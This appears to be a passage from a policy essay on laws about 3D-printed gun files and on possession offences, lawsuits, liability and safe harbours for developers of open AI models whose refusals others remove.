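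### Britain's narrower offence

In October 2024 the British MP Preet Kaur Gill proposed a law against possessing a gun blueprint. The government chose a narrower offence, in a law about articles for use in serious crime. According to the Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill 2025* (2025), the list of articles includes templates for printed gun parts, pill presses and hidden compartments in vehicles. Ministers can add to the list, and the maximum sentence is five years. The Home Office told PoliticsHome, in *Labour MP Welcomes New Law To Criminalise "Sophisticated" 3D Guns*, that it wanted to criminalise owning a template "with the intention to be used for crime", as well as supplying one.

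The *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* passed on 2 December 2025, but parts of it were still not in force the following May. It is too early to judge the offence, and official figures may not help much. A minister said in January 2026 that published crime statistics don't count offences with printed guns separately, according to Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026).

British courts had already jailed people under ordinary gun law. In 2023 two men went to prison for making FGC-9s, and in late 2024 a teenager in Newport who had bought items for making a semi-automatic weapon was sentenced to almost five years. That December a minister said police had found no viable gun that was entirely printed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Guns Manufactured by 3D Printers Debate* (2024). The FGC-9 has metal parts, so it doesn't count as entirely printed.

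Britain requires a link to serious crime, which protects most hobbyists and journalists. It also means prosecutors have more to prove when police find only a file. The New South Wales offence is most useful to prosecutors in those cases.

### The Imura case in Japan

Yoshitomo Imura worked at a technical college near Tokyo and posted videos of guns he had printed. Police searched his home in April 2014 and found five printed guns but no ammunition. At least two of the guns could fire lethal rounds. That October, a court in Yokohama sentenced him to two years in prison for making and possessing guns.

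The judge criticised him for spreading information that others could copy, but the convictions were for the guns. Japan could therefore imprison him without a new law on files, though the convictions did nothing to retrieve the designs. The case was easy for the police partly because he wanted an audience.

### Lawsuits in the United States

A 2005 US federal law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. One exception allows suits against a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, which helps explain why recent cases rely on specific state laws.

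| Defendant | Plaintiff | Legal theory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer80, a kit seller | Los Angeles, 2021 | Unfair business practices and public nuisance | Settled in 2023 for $5 million |
| Defense Distributed and two related companies | San Diego County, 2024 | Selling a gun-making machine under a new name to evade a state ban | Preliminary injunction in 2025 |
| Gatalog, a gun-file network | California and San Francisco, February 2026 | Distributing gun files to unlicensed people, helping illegal manufacture and unfair competition | Pending |
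| Polymaker, a maker of printing filament | San Diego County, October 2026 | Unfair competition and false advertising | Pending |

#### Kits and machines

In 2022 a Washington, D.C., judge also ordered Polymer80 to pay about $4 million for misleading customers about whether its kits were legal. These payments hurt the company because it sold a physical product under its own name. Other sellers have stayed in business. In 2026 New Jersey's attorney general sued a Pennsylvania man she accuses of being one of the largest suppliers of ghost gun products, according to Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*.

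San Diego County's earlier case concerned the Coast Runner, a computer-controlled milling machine. California bans machines sold mainly for making guns, and the county argued that the Coast Runner was Defense Distributed's older Ghost Gunner "with a new coat of paint". The company replied that it complies fully with California law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ghost Gunner or Coast Runner* (2024). A judge granted the county a preliminary injunction the next spring, ArcaMax reported.

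#### California's case against Gatalog

Gatalog, formerly called Deterrence Dispensed, is the group behind the FGC-9. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, California's attorney general accuses it of offering files for more than 150 guns and banned accessories to anyone online. Since 2023 California has prohibited distributing such files to people who aren't licensed manufacturers, much as New Jersey does. Since January 2026 California has also prohibited helping someone make a gun illegally.

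California tested the files before suing. An analyst downloaded them in San Francisco, and investigators printed a pistol frame in about seven and a half hours. An agent then took an hour to assemble a working gun with ordinary parts. This gave California evidence of which file did what, which Defense Distributed's complaint in New Jersey had lacked.

The group's designers used pseudonyms, which had made it seem hard to take to court. But by 2026 it had a Florida corporation with named officers, and California identifies one of them as the designer "IvanTheTroll". Two of the officers also ran a company selling parts kits for the designs. The state wants penalties and a permanent injunction, and has listed 100 unnamed defendants in case it identifies more people. It didn't sue Odysee, the site that hosts the files.

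#### The filament suit

On 5 October 2026 San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes filament, the plastic that 3D printers melt. The county accuses the company of designing and marketing filament to profit from illegal guns, for instance by sponsoring people who print them and giving technical advice. It accepts that filament has many lawful uses and doesn't want to ban its sale.

Edwards (2026), in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*, objects that the county is suing Polymaker over what it said about a lawful product to customers who may live where printing a gun is legal. Edwards writes for a gun-rights site, but the objection is serious. If the county wins on the marketing alone, companies may stop talking to customers with unpopular hobbies. The county's case is stronger where it can show that Polymaker helped particular Californians break the law.

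### Whom these measures deter

A possession offence probably deters few people who are planning a shooting, because they already risk a much longer sentence than they would get for having a file. Its value is that it lets police step in before there is a gun. It may do more to deter curious people like Sun, who have jobs to lose and no wish to break the law, but they are also the least dangerous.

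Lawsuits work best against companies with assets. Polymer80 had sales to lose, and Polymaker has many customers with no interest in guns, so it could drop gun-themed marketing without losing much business. A designer with no money and no company has much less to fear from a civil judgment.

Anonymous groups are harder to deter, though police can sometimes find their members. German police identified the FGC-9's main designer and searched his home in 2021, but the files stayed online. If California wins an injunction against Gatalog, the group's officers may stop publishing files and selling parts, and new designs may appear more slowly.

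### Possessing dangerous weights

A ban like the one in New South Wales would be far too broad for ordinary open models, since hospitals, universities and programmers keep copies of them for good reasons. Such a ban makes more sense for a model that someone has altered for a single criminal purpose.

Britain has created such an offence for models optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Adapting, possessing or supplying one of these models can bring up to five years in prison, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Previously, only the images were illegal. The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets offenders who optimise a model for this use. Ministers can authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

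This approach avoids the problem of general usefulness, but it would be harder to apply to cyberattacks. OpenAI made its hacking version of gpt-oss as a safety test, and security firms build similar models to test their clients' defences. A law against "hacking models" would need an exemption for this work, and criminals would pretend to qualify. Britain's gun-template offence suggests a better criterion, which is whether the person keeps the model for use in a serious crime.

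Even an offence that rarely caught individuals could affect hosting companies and large download sites, which would delete a banned model to avoid prosecution.

### Liability for an altered copy

Suppose a criminal downloads an open model, removes its refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital can sue the criminal, if anyone finds him, but it would probably rather sue the developer. No court appears to have held a developer liable for harm done with an altered copy of its open weights.

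Under American negligence law, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer would answer that a stranger altered the model and then committed a crime with it. This defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen both acts, and the alteration is easy to foresee because people routinely strip refusals from open models within days. A court might still find that publishing was reasonable, particularly if the developer had tested an altered version first.

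The hospital would find it harder to argue that the developer aided the criminal. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding traffickers by supplying the dealers who sold them guns. Mexico's allegations that the gun makers were indifferent to what dealers did weren't enough to show aiding. A company that publishes a general model, knowing that some unidentified users will misuse it, seems even further from aiding a particular crime.

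A publisher's intent can change the result of a lawsuit. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people after following instructions in *Hit Man*, a murder manual from the American publisher Paladin Press. The victims' families sued, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let the case go to trial. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals. It settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, but the text was already online. Someone who advertises an altered model for ransomware would be in a similar position, but the original model's developer usually would not.

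Pointing out that a competitor's model was just as good may help a developer less in court than in an estimate of marginal risk. Courts are usually reluctant to excuse someone for contributing to a harm just because another person would have done the same, so a developer could be liable even if its release added little to the total number of attacks.

#### How current rules divide responsibility

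California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have made a model's original developer responsible for guarding against harm from altered copies. Responsibility would have passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if the fine-tuning used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for copies altered that way.

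From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as the maker of the new version, but a victim could still argue that the original model was defective from the start because its safeguards were easy to remove. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though companies that publish weights to attract customers may not qualify.

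Each approach has a weakness. The original developer cannot control altered copies, and Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the July industry letter concede that these copies are hard to trace. The person who altered the model may be anonymous and have no money. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that lawmakers too often assume that one company controls a product throughout its life. He reports that open-source developers recently persuaded California legislators to change proposals that made this assumption.

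### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from certain claims if it meets set conditions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) suggested one for open models, based on certification and testing. The best argument for it is that developers who give a model away receive little of its benefit, so if they had to pay for all the harm it caused, they might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm.

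Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. A legislature has to decide in advance which precautions are sufficient, and in AI those precautions could be out of date within months. A developer that had passed last year's tests would then have little financial reason to investigate a new danger. As a compromise, a legislature could let courts treat passing the tests as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence.

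The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a different kind of safe harbour. Leading American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the institute would have them release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

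Protection from antitrust law wouldn't help a lab that a hospital sued over an altered copy of its model. The proposal could even increase the labs' risk of such lawsuits by making them publish more often. But a lab that ignored the evaluators could lose a valuable legal benefit, a penalty that reviews of open models have mostly lacked. The fixed schedule could also pressure the evaluators to approve each model on time.

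### The developers who are easiest to reach

The main objection to liability is that it would fall on American and European companies, while Chinese companies, which develop most of the capable open models, would escape it. An American court could order a Chinese developer to pay, but the victim might struggle to collect unless the company had money or customers in the United States. Liability would then leave criminals able to use Chinese models, as a US licence requirement would.

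The objection is much weaker for a model well ahead of every open competitor, because no foreign developer can yet supply a replacement. American companies also have the best closed models, so for now releasing one of those would add the most to what criminals can do.

Even a developer that courts can reach may pay for only a small part of the harm. Suppose a release adds 60 attacks, as in the earlier example, and each does $1 million of damage. If investigators can identify the model in one attack in ten, and victims win half of those cases, the developer expects to pay $3 million for $60 million of harm. A company that hopes to gain $20 million from the release would go ahead. These figures are invented, but untraceable use on private machines is a real obstacle to any claim.

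A company can't pay more than it has, so a start-up with $50 million faces the same bankruptcy whether its model causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see tests before covering a release, though it would probably cap its own losses too. Weil and Arnold regard insurance as an addition to clear liability, not a substitute for it.

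Courts do have jurisdiction over some companies that run foreign models. American companies host Chinese models for paying customers, and a victim could sue a host that ignored clear signs of an attack. The risk of a lawsuit would give hosts a reason to watch for abuse, whichever country a model came from.
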